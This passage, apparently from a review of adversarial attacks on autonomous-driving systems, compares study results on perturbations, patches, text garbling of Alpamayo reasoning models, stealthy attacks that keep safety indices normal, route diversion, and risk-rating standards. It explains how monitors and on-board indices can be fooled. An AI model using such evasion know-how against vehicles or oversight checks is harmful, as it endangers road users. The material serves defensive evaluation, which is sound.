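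Lane keeping improved in some of the dangerous drives. With blur in every fourth frame, Transfuser's average distance from the lane centre fell from 0.23 to 0.13 m, but it had three collisions. Its penalty of 0.18 can only come from hitting two vehicles and a pedestrian.

The agents' lidar worked normally throughout but did not make up for the corrupted images. Interfuser's scores fell less than Transfuser's in most settings. Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which restricts the final driving commands, although the controller's caution had left a quarter of the route unfinished in the drive without an attack.

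### Making a planner choose a dangerous path

Bouzidi and colleagues tested four planners on NAVSIM. Each starts from a fixed set of candidate paths, from 20 in DiffusionDrive to 16,384 in GTRS-Dense. A neural network scores the candidates using the camera images, and the vehicle follows the highest-scoring one. An attacker therefore only has to raise the score of a dangerous path slightly above that of a safe one, and doesn't need to hide an object or create a phantom.

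The attacker had white-box access to each planner. In the digital attack, the researchers changed each colour value in the front camera image by at most 3 per cent, with a new pattern for every scene. In what they call a physical attack, they pasted a patch onto the image of a nearby vehicle, covering half the vehicle's height and half its width. They didn't print the patch or photograph it on a road.

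| Planner | Attack | PDM score | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with unsafe TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Digital | 0.91 → 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 4.3% → 52.7% |
| GTRS-DP | Digital | 0.78 → 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 12.1% → 58.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | Digital | 0.83 → 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 10.0% → 51.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | Digital | 0.83 → 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 8.2% → 27.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | Patch | 0.91 → 0.79 | 1.3% → 13.6% | 4.9% → 22.8% |
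| GTRS-DP | Patch | 0.80 → 0.78 | 9.3% → 10.7% | 9.5% → 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | Patch | 0.93 → 0.86 | 2.6% → 9.1% | 2.7% → 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | Patch | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.7% → 2.9% | 0.8% → 2.6% |

The results come from half of the benchmark's 136 recorded drives. The scores without an attack differ between the two tests, probably because the patch tests used only scenes with a suitable vehicle 5 to 10 m away.

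The digital attack lowered the PDM score of every planner and raised its collision and unsafe-TTC rates. The attacker's objective matters as much as the size of the change. A different attack, with the same limit on pixel changes, tried to distort DiffusionDrive's internal representation of the scene as much as possible, but the planner's score stayed at 0.92. Similarly, in the KITTI experiment, a large loss of detection accuracy left lane keeping intact.

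GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense include networks that predict whether each candidate path would lead to a collision or an unsafe TTC. These built-in safety indices use the same camera images as the rest of the planner, so the attack can mislead them too. GTRS-Dense lost the least of the four, but GTRS-Aug lost 73 per cent of its score. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend checking the chosen path separately, using geometry rather than a neural network. This check would still need a reliable source for the positions of other vehicles.

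### How strong is the patch result?

With the patch, DiffusionDrive's unsafe-TTC rate rose nearly fivefold, from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent, while its PDM score fell by only 13 per cent, because the score averages over all scenes and most of them went as before. Collisions account for about 0.11 of the 0.12 lost, since they rose by about 12 percentage points and each one removes a score of around 0.9. The unsafe-TTC rate is the more sensitive warning here, but it can miss collisions. For GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, the patch produced slightly more collisions than unsafe TTC values, so a few collisions must have happened without failing the TTC test.

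Some of the rise occurs because the patch covers part of the vehicle ahead, whatever its pattern. A patch with a random pattern raised DiffusionDrive's unsafe-TTC rate to 7.1 per cent, and the crafted patch raised it to three times that. For GTRS-DP, the crafted patch had little more effect than the random one.

The researchers also optimised a new patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive. A real attacker would have to prepare the patch before knowing exactly what the camera will see, so these figures are probably too high for a patch on a real road.

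The reported attack success rates are less informative, because an attack counts as a success if it lowers the score at all. By that standard, the random patch succeeded in 42 to 55 per cent of drives and the crafted patch in 51 to 69 per cent. For GTRS-Aug the two rates are 48 and 51 per cent, although only the crafted patch had a clear effect on collisions.

Bouzidi and colleagues created digital perturbations on one planner and applied them to the others. The perturbations had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners. The GTRS planners share an image-processing network, and a perturbation made for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78. An attacker without white-box access to the vehicle's software would therefore need a similar planner to practise on.

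Simple defences gave uneven results. In a smaller test, smoothing the images raised DiffusionDrive's score under attack from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.93 without one. It made almost no difference to the GTRS planners' scores.

### Garbled text and reasoning models

*ReasonBreak* (2026) examines two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Both take in camera images and a text instruction, write a short explanation (for example, that the car is slowing down to keep its distance), and output a path. The attacker garbles the text with scrambled words, odd capitals and typos but leaves the images unchanged. This doesn't attack perception, but the experiment is useful here because the same models were tested in both open and closed loop.

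In closed-loop simulation, the attack on the path succeeded in 36 of 50 clips (72 per cent) for Alpamayo 1 and 24 of 50 (48 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. An attack counted as a success if the vehicle strayed farther from the recorded path than it did without the attack, beyond a set threshold and for long enough to rule out a brief jolt. A success did not require a crash, and for Alpamayo 1, successful attacks added only about three or four collisions.

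Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and it did so less often under some attacks. The researchers don't count this as an improvement, because attacking a vehicle that is already unstable can replace one type of failure with another.

The open-loop tests used 195 recorded samples and allowed up to 100 attempts at garbling each text. They show how little some success rates reveal about safety. For Alpamayo 1, attacks on the written explanation as a whole succeeded in 84 per cent of cases, yet in those cases the collision rate fell slightly, from 8.6 to 7.7 per cent. Attacks on the path succeeded less often but did more harm:

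| Successful attacks on the path | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 34% | 12% |
| Collision rate | 9.8% → 15.6% | 0% → 10.7% |
| Average lowest TTC | 1.24 s → 1.09 s | 1.81 s → 1.68 s |

Average TTC hardly changed for Alpamayo 1.5, although collisions rose from none to one in nine or ten cases. An average can hide a few collisions among many ordinary drives. The sample is also very small, since 12 per cent of 195 is about 22 cases, two of which ended in a collision.

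### Tests on small vehicles

Most of these results come from simulation or recordings, but *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports tests on real hardware, a small wheeled robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 m/s with one camera. The researchers ran ten 13-second trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack. For the digital attacks, they assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software.

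They measured how far the steering command departed from its normal value, how long each frame took to process, and the frame rate:

| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time per frame | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | −6.5% | +4% |
| Image changes, one step per frame | 0.27 | +24% | −21% |
| Image changes, ten steps per frame | 0.42 | +3,360% | −69% |
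| Dropped camera frames | 0.08 | +25% | −75% |

An attacker can project the lines without access to the software. They disturbed the steering as much as the one-step digital attack did, but the computer kept running normally, so a monitor that watches only processing time and frame rate would miss them. The strongest digital attack slowed the vehicle mainly because the researchers calculated the image changes on the vehicle's own computer, and a different setup might not cause that delay.

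None of these numbers is a safety index in the usual sense, because the tests did not measure collisions, lane departures or distance from the intended path. A steering deviation of 0.27 could take the vehicle off the track or merely make it wobble. Dropped frames barely changed the steering command, but steering by old images may still be dangerous at higher speed.

### Which safety systems prevent accidents?

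A car has protections besides its perception software. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several of them with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The human driver remains responsible while using it.

They wrote errors directly into OpenPilot's perception output instead of using actual patches, with error sizes taken from earlier patch studies. One error added between 10 and 38 m to the distance to the car ahead. Another changed the curvature of the car's intended path by 3 per cent. A third set of tests combined the two. For each kind of error, they ran six traffic scenarios from two starting positions, ten times each, for a total of 120 simulated drives. Without any protection, all the attacked drives ended in an accident.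 Of 120 drives without an attack, 12 also ended in an accident, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

The protections were:

- a simulated driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds by braking or steering
- a command check that limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s²
- automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when TTC falls below a threshold
- a neural network that takes over when its own commands differ too much from OpenPilot's.

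The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Active protection | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command check and AEB using the attacked data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, command check and AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| AEB using the attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
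| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Neural network | 33% | 40% | 23% |

Emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it used its own sensor, but only a fifth of them when it used the attacked data. An index computed from attacked data can be badly wrong just when the car needs to brake. Time to collision (TTC), for example, is the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose the car is doing 50 mph and is 20 m behind another car doing 30 mph. The true TTC is 2.2 seconds, and the system should brake with full force. If perception adds 38 m to the gap, TTC appears to be 6.5 seconds. Braking begins only at 5.9 seconds, so the system does not brake.

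False curvature was harder to deal with. Emergency braking still prevented about 40 per cent of these accidents, because the car often came close enough to the one ahead to trigger the brakes before it left its lane. The driver alone prevented 78 per cent with a reaction time of 1 second and 40 per cent with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds.

A single accident type is a poor measure of a defence. Against false distances, the neural network cut collisions with the car ahead from 83 per cent of drives to 2 per cent, but in 66 per cent of drives the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle alongside. Chen and colleagues also gave the network correct sensor data, which an attacked car might lack.

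### When protections get in each other's way

The driver alone did better against the combined errors than the driver with any of the automatic systems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking overriding the driver, which can interrupt the steering that would have kept the car in its lane.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the worst of these combinations, at 38 per cent, had no emergency braking, only the driver and the command check. Adding emergency braking to that pair raised the figure to 50 or 52 per cent. Nearly all of the loss came from cars leaving their lane, which happened in 54 per cent of drives with the check and 23 per cent without it. The check may have stopped the driver from braking hard enough to slow the car before it drifted out, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

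The driver model is also simple, with fixed rules and a fixed reaction time. A real driver might notice the drift earlier, or miss it while looking at a phone. The comparison is still a reason to test protections together, because adding up the accidents each system prevents alone doesn't show how many they prevent when combined.

### Comparing the experiments

| Study | What the attacker knows or controls | Test | Sample | Example result |
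|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | Camera images, no access to the agent | Closed loop, simulated | One route, apparently one drive per setting | Driving score 100 → 0.13 |
| Bouzidi and colleagues, digital | Full knowledge of the planner | Recorded scenes | Half of 136 drives | PDM score 0.78 → 0.16 |
| Bouzidi and colleagues, patch | Full knowledge of the planner | Recorded scenes | Half of 136 drives | Unsafe TTC 4.9% → 22.8% |
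| *ReasonBreak* | Text input, can query the model | Closed loop, simulated | 50 clips | Path altered in 72% and 48% |
| *Experimental Evaluation* | Break-in to the software, or a projector | Small real vehicle | 10 trials per attack | Steering deviation 0.018 → 0.27 |
| Chen and colleagues | Errors written into perception output | Closed loop, simulated | 120 drives per kind of error | Accidents 10% → 100% |

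Both composite scores dropped sharply when an attack caused collisions, because each includes a collision term as a multiplier. They are much less reliable as a measure of how dangerous the driving became. CARLA's score can rise under attack if the vehicle was too cautious before, and a car that stops can score as low as one that crashes repeatedly. Reporting collisions, red-light violations and unsafe time-to-collision (TTC) separately avoids most of these problems.

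Several narrower measures stayed normal or improved while the vehicle became more dangerous. Transfuser kept closer to the lane centre but hit other road users. DiffusionDrive left the road slightly less often with the patch (in 1.2 per cent of scenes instead of 1.9) but caused ten times as many collisions.

White-box results show how badly a system can fail when the attacker knows everything about it. They help developers find weaknesses, but DiffusionDrive's 38 per cent collision rate does not measure the risk on public roads. To estimate that risk, we would also need to know how often attackers obtain such access and whether the attack works through a real camera. Sahu and colleagues' attacks needed no knowledge of the agents, so they better represent what an outsider could attempt. But the researchers applied the blur and interference in software and assumed that an attacker could produce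 them on a moving car.

Tests on recorded scenes can overstate or understate the effect of an attack. A real vehicle plans a new path many times a second, so it might recover from one bad choice that NAVSIM follows to the end. But an attack that lasts several seconds can push the vehicle further off course with each new plan. *ReasonBreak* gives some evidence of this build-up. For Alpamayo 1, the attack on the path succeeded in 34 per cent of open-loop samples with up to 100 attempts each, and in 72 per cent of closed-loop clips with one random corruption at each step. The two tests define success differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

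Small samples leave wide margins of error even where the effect is clear. With 50 clips, the 95 per cent interval for a success rate of 72 per cent runs from about 58 to 84 per cent. Bouzidi and colleagues also report a patch test on a single drive, in which DiffusionDrive's collision rate doubled from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent. The rates in that test are multiples of one-twelfth, so collisions probably rose from two scenes to four. More scenes would narrow the margins, but only for attacks that try to make the vehicle crash, stop or swerve, because an attacker who wants to send it down a different road might not need to cause any infraction.

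## Which attacks leave the indices looking normal?

A safety index can miss an attack for two reasons. If the vehicle calculates the index from its own perception, an attack that falsifies its perception also falsifies the index. The attacker may also want something other than a crash, in which case an index of crashes and near misses can be accurate without showing the attack.

### When the attacked perception supplies the data

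Take again the car driving at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another doing 10 m/s. If an attack removes the front car from the object list, the software has no gap to divide by the closing speed, so the on-board TTC becomes infinite. The real gap keeps shrinking by 10 m every second:

| Time since the front car vanished | True gap | True TTC | Braking required | On-board TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 4 s | 1.25 m/s² | Infinite |
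| 2 s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | Infinite |
| 3 s | 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² | Infinite |

At a gap of 6.25 m, the car would have to brake at 8 m/s², the limit of its brakes. If it hits the front car, the failure shows up in the crash rate. But if the front car turns off the road after three seconds, the log contains no near miss, even though the true TTC fell to 1 second.

A false distance is harder to spot, because the log still shows a car ahead. Suppose perception overstates the gap by half, and the car starts braking when its TTC reads 2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the measured gap is 20 m, but the true gap is 13.3 m and the true TTC is 1.33 seconds. The required deceleration is therefore 3.75 m/s² instead of 2.5. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², its true TTC falls to 1.15 seconds, while the lowest value in the log is 1.73. This is a near miss under the common limit of 1.5 seconds,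 but an analysis of the log would not find it.

This example assumes that the closing speed is correct, for instance because radar measures it. If the software instead calculates the closing speed from changes in the gap, it overstates both the gap and the closing speed by half. These errors cancel out in TTC, which remains correct. The required braking depends on the square of the closing speed, so it comes out 50 per cent too high and the situation looks more dangerous than it is. With a correct closing speed, the required braking comes out a third too low, and the situation looks safer than it is.

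### A good record from a car that crashes

In the OpenPilot experiments by Chen and colleagues, emergency braking needed its own sensor to cope with false distances. The results also show how misleading the on-board record can be. In 120 drives with attacked data, the emergency brakes activated 23 times and there were 97 collisions. With an independent sensor, the brakes activated 120 times and there were no collisions. An index that counts emergency braking as a warning sign would therefore rate the car as safer without the independent sensor, despite the collisions.

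The simulated error also grew as the cars came closer, from 15 m at distances just above 20 m to 38 m below 20 m. With the follower at 50 mph and the front car at 30 mph, the on-board TTC would jump from 3.9 to 6.5 seconds as the gap fell below 20 m. A check on whether cars move plausibly should flag the front car's sudden apparent jump of 23 m, but a TTC threshold would not, because a higher TTC indicates less danger. At very short range, such as 2 m, OpenPilot stopped detecting the front car and accelerated into it.

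An attacker can also choose errors that the safety systems are unlikely to catch. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, tested this on OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They note that most emergency braking systems rely partly on the same detection of that car. In simulation, their attack succeeded in 82.6 per cent of runs even with a simulated driver and emergency braking active, while the safety systems stopped all the simpler attacks tested for comparison. The attack is demanding, however, because the attacker must read and alter live camera images.

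Phantoms distort the index in the opposite direction. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* points out that TTC does not distinguish the consequences of phantoms from those of missed objects. A phantom directly ahead gives a very low on-board TTC, so the log records a near miss with an object that isn't there, while the real danger may be the car behind.

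### Finding an independent reference

Discovering these errors requires comparing the attacked perception with another source, and a second sensor on the vehicle is the only one that can help it brake in time. If the camera loses the car ahead but radar still detects an object getting closer, the disagreement is a warning. But a single object can deceive both camera and lidar, as in earlier work cited in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025). The two sensors' outputs then match but are wrong, so comparing them gives no warning.

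Software can also check whether the data are plausible. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares how an object looks with how it moves. An attacker may be able to make something look like a car, but can't fully control its apparent motion. On nuScenes, the method had a correction accuracy of 92.1 per cent, which fell to 72.4 per cent when attackers adapted to it. The method starts from the boxes that the detector returns, so it has nothing to compare if the detector never reports the object.

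Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, build such a check into a risk score. They combine three warning signs, each scaled from 0 to 1: a short TTC, unusual lidar readings, and a difference between the planned and the actual curve of the path. The score is

*risk = 1 − (1 − w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>)(1 − w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>)(1 − w<sub>3</sub>r<sub>3</sub>)*

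where the *r* values are the warning signs and the weights *w* add up to 1. If a lidar attack hides the front car, the TTC term contributes nothing, but the lidar term can still raise the score. With equal weights, it can raise it only to 0.33, even when the lidar readings could hardly be stranger. The weights therefore decide whether a single strong sign of tampering is enough to trigger a response.

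Roadside sensors measure the gap between two cars without using either car's perception. A camera at the junction would have recorded the true TTC of 1 second in the first example. This works only where the equipment is installed, and roadside tracking also makes errors. An altered object might cause errors in the roadside camera's tracking too, although the camera views it from a different angle and uses different software.

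In a simulator, the true positions are always available, so testers can calculate one TTC from them and another from the vehicle's object list. The difference between the two measures how much the attack has distorted the index.

On the road, investigators can reconstruct the scene afterwards from stored sensor data. If someone altered a sign or an object, the camera recorded it correctly, and a person looking at the images can usually see what perception missed. If the sensor measurement was false, investigators need data from another sensor. Reconstruction takes time, and an uneventful log, unlike a crash, gives them no obvious reason to start. Records of hard braking can help them choose which drives to examine, because the car can measure its own deceleration without detecting any other object. The braking in the false-distance example, at 5 m/s², is well above the 3 m/s² threshold that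 Google's researchers used.

### A car led to the wrong place

None of these references helps if the index measures the wrong thing. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Abdo and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack designed to avoid crashes. The attacker drives ahead of a camera-based automated car and influences its steering so that it takes different turns and ends up where the attacker wants.

The researchers took 13 planned routes in the CARLA simulator and made three diversions from each, with one, two and three junctions. An attack succeeded if the car came within about 6 m of the attacker's destination in the time allowed. They tested two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP, and diverted each on 34 of 39 routes (87 per cent). Across both agents, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three.

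No passengers took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would notice. Sun and colleagues argue that a rider in an unfamiliar city might not, and they judged how conspicuous the attack was from the way the car drove. For comparison, they sent the same car along the diverted routes without an attack:

| Measure | Same route, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking count, average | 97 | 44 |
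| Steering reversals, average | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Curvature of the path, average | 3.47 | 2.89 |
| Red lights run | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Stop signs violated | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Under attack, the hard-braking count fell by more than half, probably because the car was following another vehicle that matched its speed. The car therefore looked safer by this measure, although the counts are so high that they probably include every moment of hard braking rather than separate events. The only sign of a problem was two stop-sign violations. In both, the car stopped behind the attacker's vehicle but did not stop again at the line, a mistake human drivers often make too.

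The distances were short, averaging 122 m in an earlier version of the paper, so the attack changed only a few turns. In a separate test on one route, it failed in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and light, two of them with heavy rain. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced TCP's diversions from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. The team also tried the attack indoors on a small model car, but measured only whether it steered in the intended direction. Both agents rely mainly on a camera, and the results don't show what would happen to a robotaxi that also uses lidar and a detailed map.

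A simple measure could detect the diversion. Route completion, one of the two factors in CARLA's driving score, falls as soon as the car takes a wrong turn. An operator could also compare the car's position with its planned route, provided the position data are sound and the comparison allows for detours around roadworks and closed streets. Crash rates and near-miss measures don't include this comparison.

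### Induced stops and blocked streets

An attacker who only wants to stop a car needs less control over it. In the mirror tests, a lidar phantom brought a real automated vehicle to an emergency stop. Xie and colleagues name traffic congestion as a possible aim of perception attacks, but their experiments measured detection accuracy and a simulated collision, not effects on traffic.

The following cases show what can happen around a stopped robotaxi, although nobody appears to have deceived a sensor in them. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarises a San Francisco rider's account of an attack one night in May 2026. Two people battered an immobilised Waymo and shattered the windscreen while he sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, he could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. The police classified the incident as "malicious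 mischief". Waymo refused to give him the car's video, saying that he had not provided a proper legal justification. Outsiders therefore need the operator's cooperation to reconstruct such an event.

Accidental stops have affected far more people. On 4 July 2026, Waymo vehicles blocked streets in San Francisco after the fireworks, and the mayor wrote that they had brought traffic to a standstill. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some had run out of charge. During a power cut the previous December, many stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation in which officials in Austin said Waymo vehicles had obstructed emergency services, including during the response to a mass shooting. A cyclist in San Francisco is suing over brain and spinal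 injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymo vehicles blocking a cycle lane.

These incidents show the harm that stationary cars can do, but not how easily an attacker could cause it. The large blockages happened because something affected many vehicles at once, whereas a mirror stops one car at a time. A single car can still cause serious harm if it blocks an ambulance.

### Which indices would count these events?

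| Index | Front car missing from the object list, no crash | Car led off its route | Car stopped, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | No | No | No |
| TTC from the car's own perception | No | No | Only if a phantom causes the stop |
| Hard-braking count | Only if the car brakes late | No, it fell in the test | Only if the stop is abrupt |
| CARLA driving score | No | Yes, through route completion | Yes, if the car can't finish |
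| California's reports of stopped vehicles | No | No | Yes |

The last row is fairly new. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) oversees robotaxi passenger services in the state. Under its earlier rules, operators had to report counts of collisions, traffic citations and stops to pick up or drop off passengers too far from the kerb, but not details of cars that got stuck. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, and other city bodies complained that these rules left "large gaps" in what regulators and the public knew about driverless cars. In November 2024, CPUC (2024) announced that operators would also have to report stoppage events, which it defines as situations in which vehicles have stopped "and are not moving when they should be".

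That definition covers both a car stopped by a phantom object and one with a flat battery, so a rising count would show a problem but not its cause. The number of stops also reveals little about the harm, which depends partly on where the car stops and for how long. Two minutes in an empty side street count as one event, the same as two minutes in front of a fire engine.

Attack studies can have a similar gap. In their lidar test, Wasif and colleagues counted a phantom attack as successful only if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds. With their protection active, the success rate was 11 per cent. If the car stopped safely in the middle of traffic, the attack counted as a failure, although the attacker may have wanted only to stop the car.

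### Are these safety problems at all?

One could argue that diverting a passenger is a police matter and that blocking a street is a service problem. There is good reason to keep such events out of a safety index, because crash rates are useful when they count one kind of event in the same way for every fleet. If an operator added vandalism to the rate, a fleet in a rough district would look less safe than one in a quiet suburb, even with identical cars. An index that combined delays with injuries would also need a way to weigh minutes of delay against injuries.

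Crash statistics already include harm that other people cause. If a drunk driver hits a waiting robotaxi, the crash counts, and it would also count if someone rammed the car on purpose. Excluding an event because someone intended it would be inconsistent. It makes more sense to ask who could be hurt and whether the vehicle's behaviour affected the outcome. The trapped rider was in physical danger, and a human driver might have driven away. A patient can die because a car delayed an ambulance, even if the two vehicles never touched. A traffic jam that only makes people late is a service problem, and a separate count of blocked streets is enough to track it.

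California's regulators also treat stoppages as a safety matter. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* bases the stoppage reports on the commission's duty to promote passenger safety. Transportation Today's *California updates reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles* says the reports are meant to help understand how interruptions affect passenger and public safety. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, on rules from 2026, lists immobilised vehicles among its "new safety metrics", alongside system failures and hard braking.

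Waymo told CNN that the reported incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is a fair defence of its everyday service, and could be checked with a rate of stoppages per mile. It is a weaker answer to deliberate attacks, because the rate at which cars get stuck by accident is a poor guide to how often someone could stop them on purpose. The diverted car in the study by Sun and colleagues would not raise the stoppage rate either, because it kept moving and stopped only where it was supposed to until it reached the wrong destination.

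## How do safety and security standards rate risk?

Engineers have to decide which dangers need the most work, even when they have no record to measure. This is the case for any vehicle still in development, and for attacks on a fleet that has never been attacked. Engineers following industry standards therefore sort hazards into classes by judgement, using one method for accidental failures and another for attacks. Either method could apply to a robotaxi that misses a stop sign while a cyclist is crossing, because the cause could be a failure or an attack.

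### The missed sign as a safety hazard

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, has engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They start from a malfunction, in this case perception failing to report the stop sign, and rate the situation on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). A car that hits a cyclist at 30 mph can kill, so the rating is S3.
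- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter. A city robotaxi meets stop signs on almost every trip, which is E4.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and describes whether the driver or anyone else involved could still prevent the harm. The robotaxi has no driver and the cyclist has little time to react, so the rating is C3.

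A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The result is the same as adding the ratings, where a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. The missed stop sign has a total of 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets ASIL D, the strictest level.

A small change in judgement can change the level. Engineers can estimate exposure from how often a situation occurs or from its share of driving time. If the robotaxi spends 5 per cent of its time approaching stop signs, its exposure by time is E3 and the level falls to ASIL C. The level also falls to C if the same software runs in a car with an attentive driver who would catch at least nine in ten such errors.

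The ASIL determines how strictly a company must develop and check the system. It doesn't predict crashes, because none of the three ratings covers how often perception misses a sign. Exposure, for example, is based on how often the car encounters stop signs, whether or not it detects them.

The standard does contain one failure rate, a target for ASIL D of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, which is 2.5 billion miles at 25 mph. This target covers components that break, such as a memory chip, but not a neural network that runs as programmed and still misses the sign. *The quantitative risk norm* (Warg et al., 2020) proposed a version of HARA for automated vehicles that limits how often each class of harm may occur, but it isn't part of the standard.

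### The same sign as a security threat

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). They list what needs protecting, such as the perception system's output, and describe how someone could tamper with it. Then they rate the impact and feasibility of each attack.

Engineers rate impact on four levels, from negligible to severe, separately for safety, finances, vehicle operation and privacy. A cyclist's death is a severe safety impact. A phantom object that stops the car without hurting anyone can still have an operational impact, so a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) can record some events that crash rates and near-miss measures leave out.

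Feasibility describes how hard the attack would be. In one scoring method from the standard's annex, engineers add up points for five obstacles, and more points mean a harder attack. Suppose an expert needs up to a month to prepare an altered stop sign with ordinary equipment. The result then depends on how much the attacker must find out about the vehicle's software:

| Obstacle | Software is public | Software is confidential | Software is strictly confidential |
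|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Access to the target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium | Low |
| Risk value with severe impact (1 to 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The last row uses the standard's example risk matrix, but companies may define their own. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share (for instance through insurance) or accept the risk.

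A risk value of 4 isn't a rate per mile either, because feasibility measures the effort an attack takes, not how often anyone will try it. The five obstacles don't include motive, so an easy attack that nobody has a reason to carry out can score higher than a difficult one that a determined group is preparing. The scores also depend on what counts as a successful attack. An engineer who rated Wang and colleagues' stop signs by how often they fooled a detector would have overrated attacks that never made the vehicle cross the line under normal braking.

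| | HARA (ISO 26262) | TARA (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Perception fails to report the sign | Someone makes perception miss the sign |
| Ratings | Severity S3, exposure E4, controllability C3 | Impact severe, feasibility medium |
| Result | ASIL D | Risk value 4 |
| Missing for a rate per mile | How often perception fails | How often someone attacks, and how often the attack works |

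### How other standards treat attacks

ISO 26262 requires companies to keep their safety and cybersecurity teams in contact, but it has no method for rating an attacker.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but not cybersecurity threats or deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

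Altered signs can fall under either standard. If random graffiti hides the lettering, the failure belongs under ISO 21448. A pattern designed to defeat the detector is a security matter and fits most naturally under ISO/SAE 21434, although the camera and software work the same way in both cases. A company could test both kinds of sign together, but good results with random graffiti would be weak evidence that the system can handle an optimised pattern. ISO/SAE 21434, however, covers the security of the vehicle's electronic systems, which an attacker who alters a sign never touches. A security team could therefore overlook altered signs unless someone is assigned to consider them.

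ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers AI in road vehicles. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes it as the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks. The paper reports that the specification addresses lack of robustness, the weakness that perception attacks exploit, and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. These measures can make an attack harder, but companies still need ISO/SAE 21434 to rate the attacker.

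UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it explicitly names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. A developer therefore can't leave attacks on perception out of the safety case. UL 4600 also calls for a security plan, but leaves the details to other standards. It sets no minimum level of resistance to attacks, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

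### A risk assessment of neural networks

Pavlitska and colleagues published their study in April 2026. They first compared nine standards and laws on five weaknesses of neural networks:

- poor performance on unfamiliar data (generalization)
- heavy demand for computing power (efficiency)
- decisions that nobody can trace (explainability)
- physically impossible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air (plausibility)
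- sensitivity to small or deliberate changes in the input (robustness).

In their comparison, only UL 4600 covers all five weaknesses, and ISO 26262 covers none.

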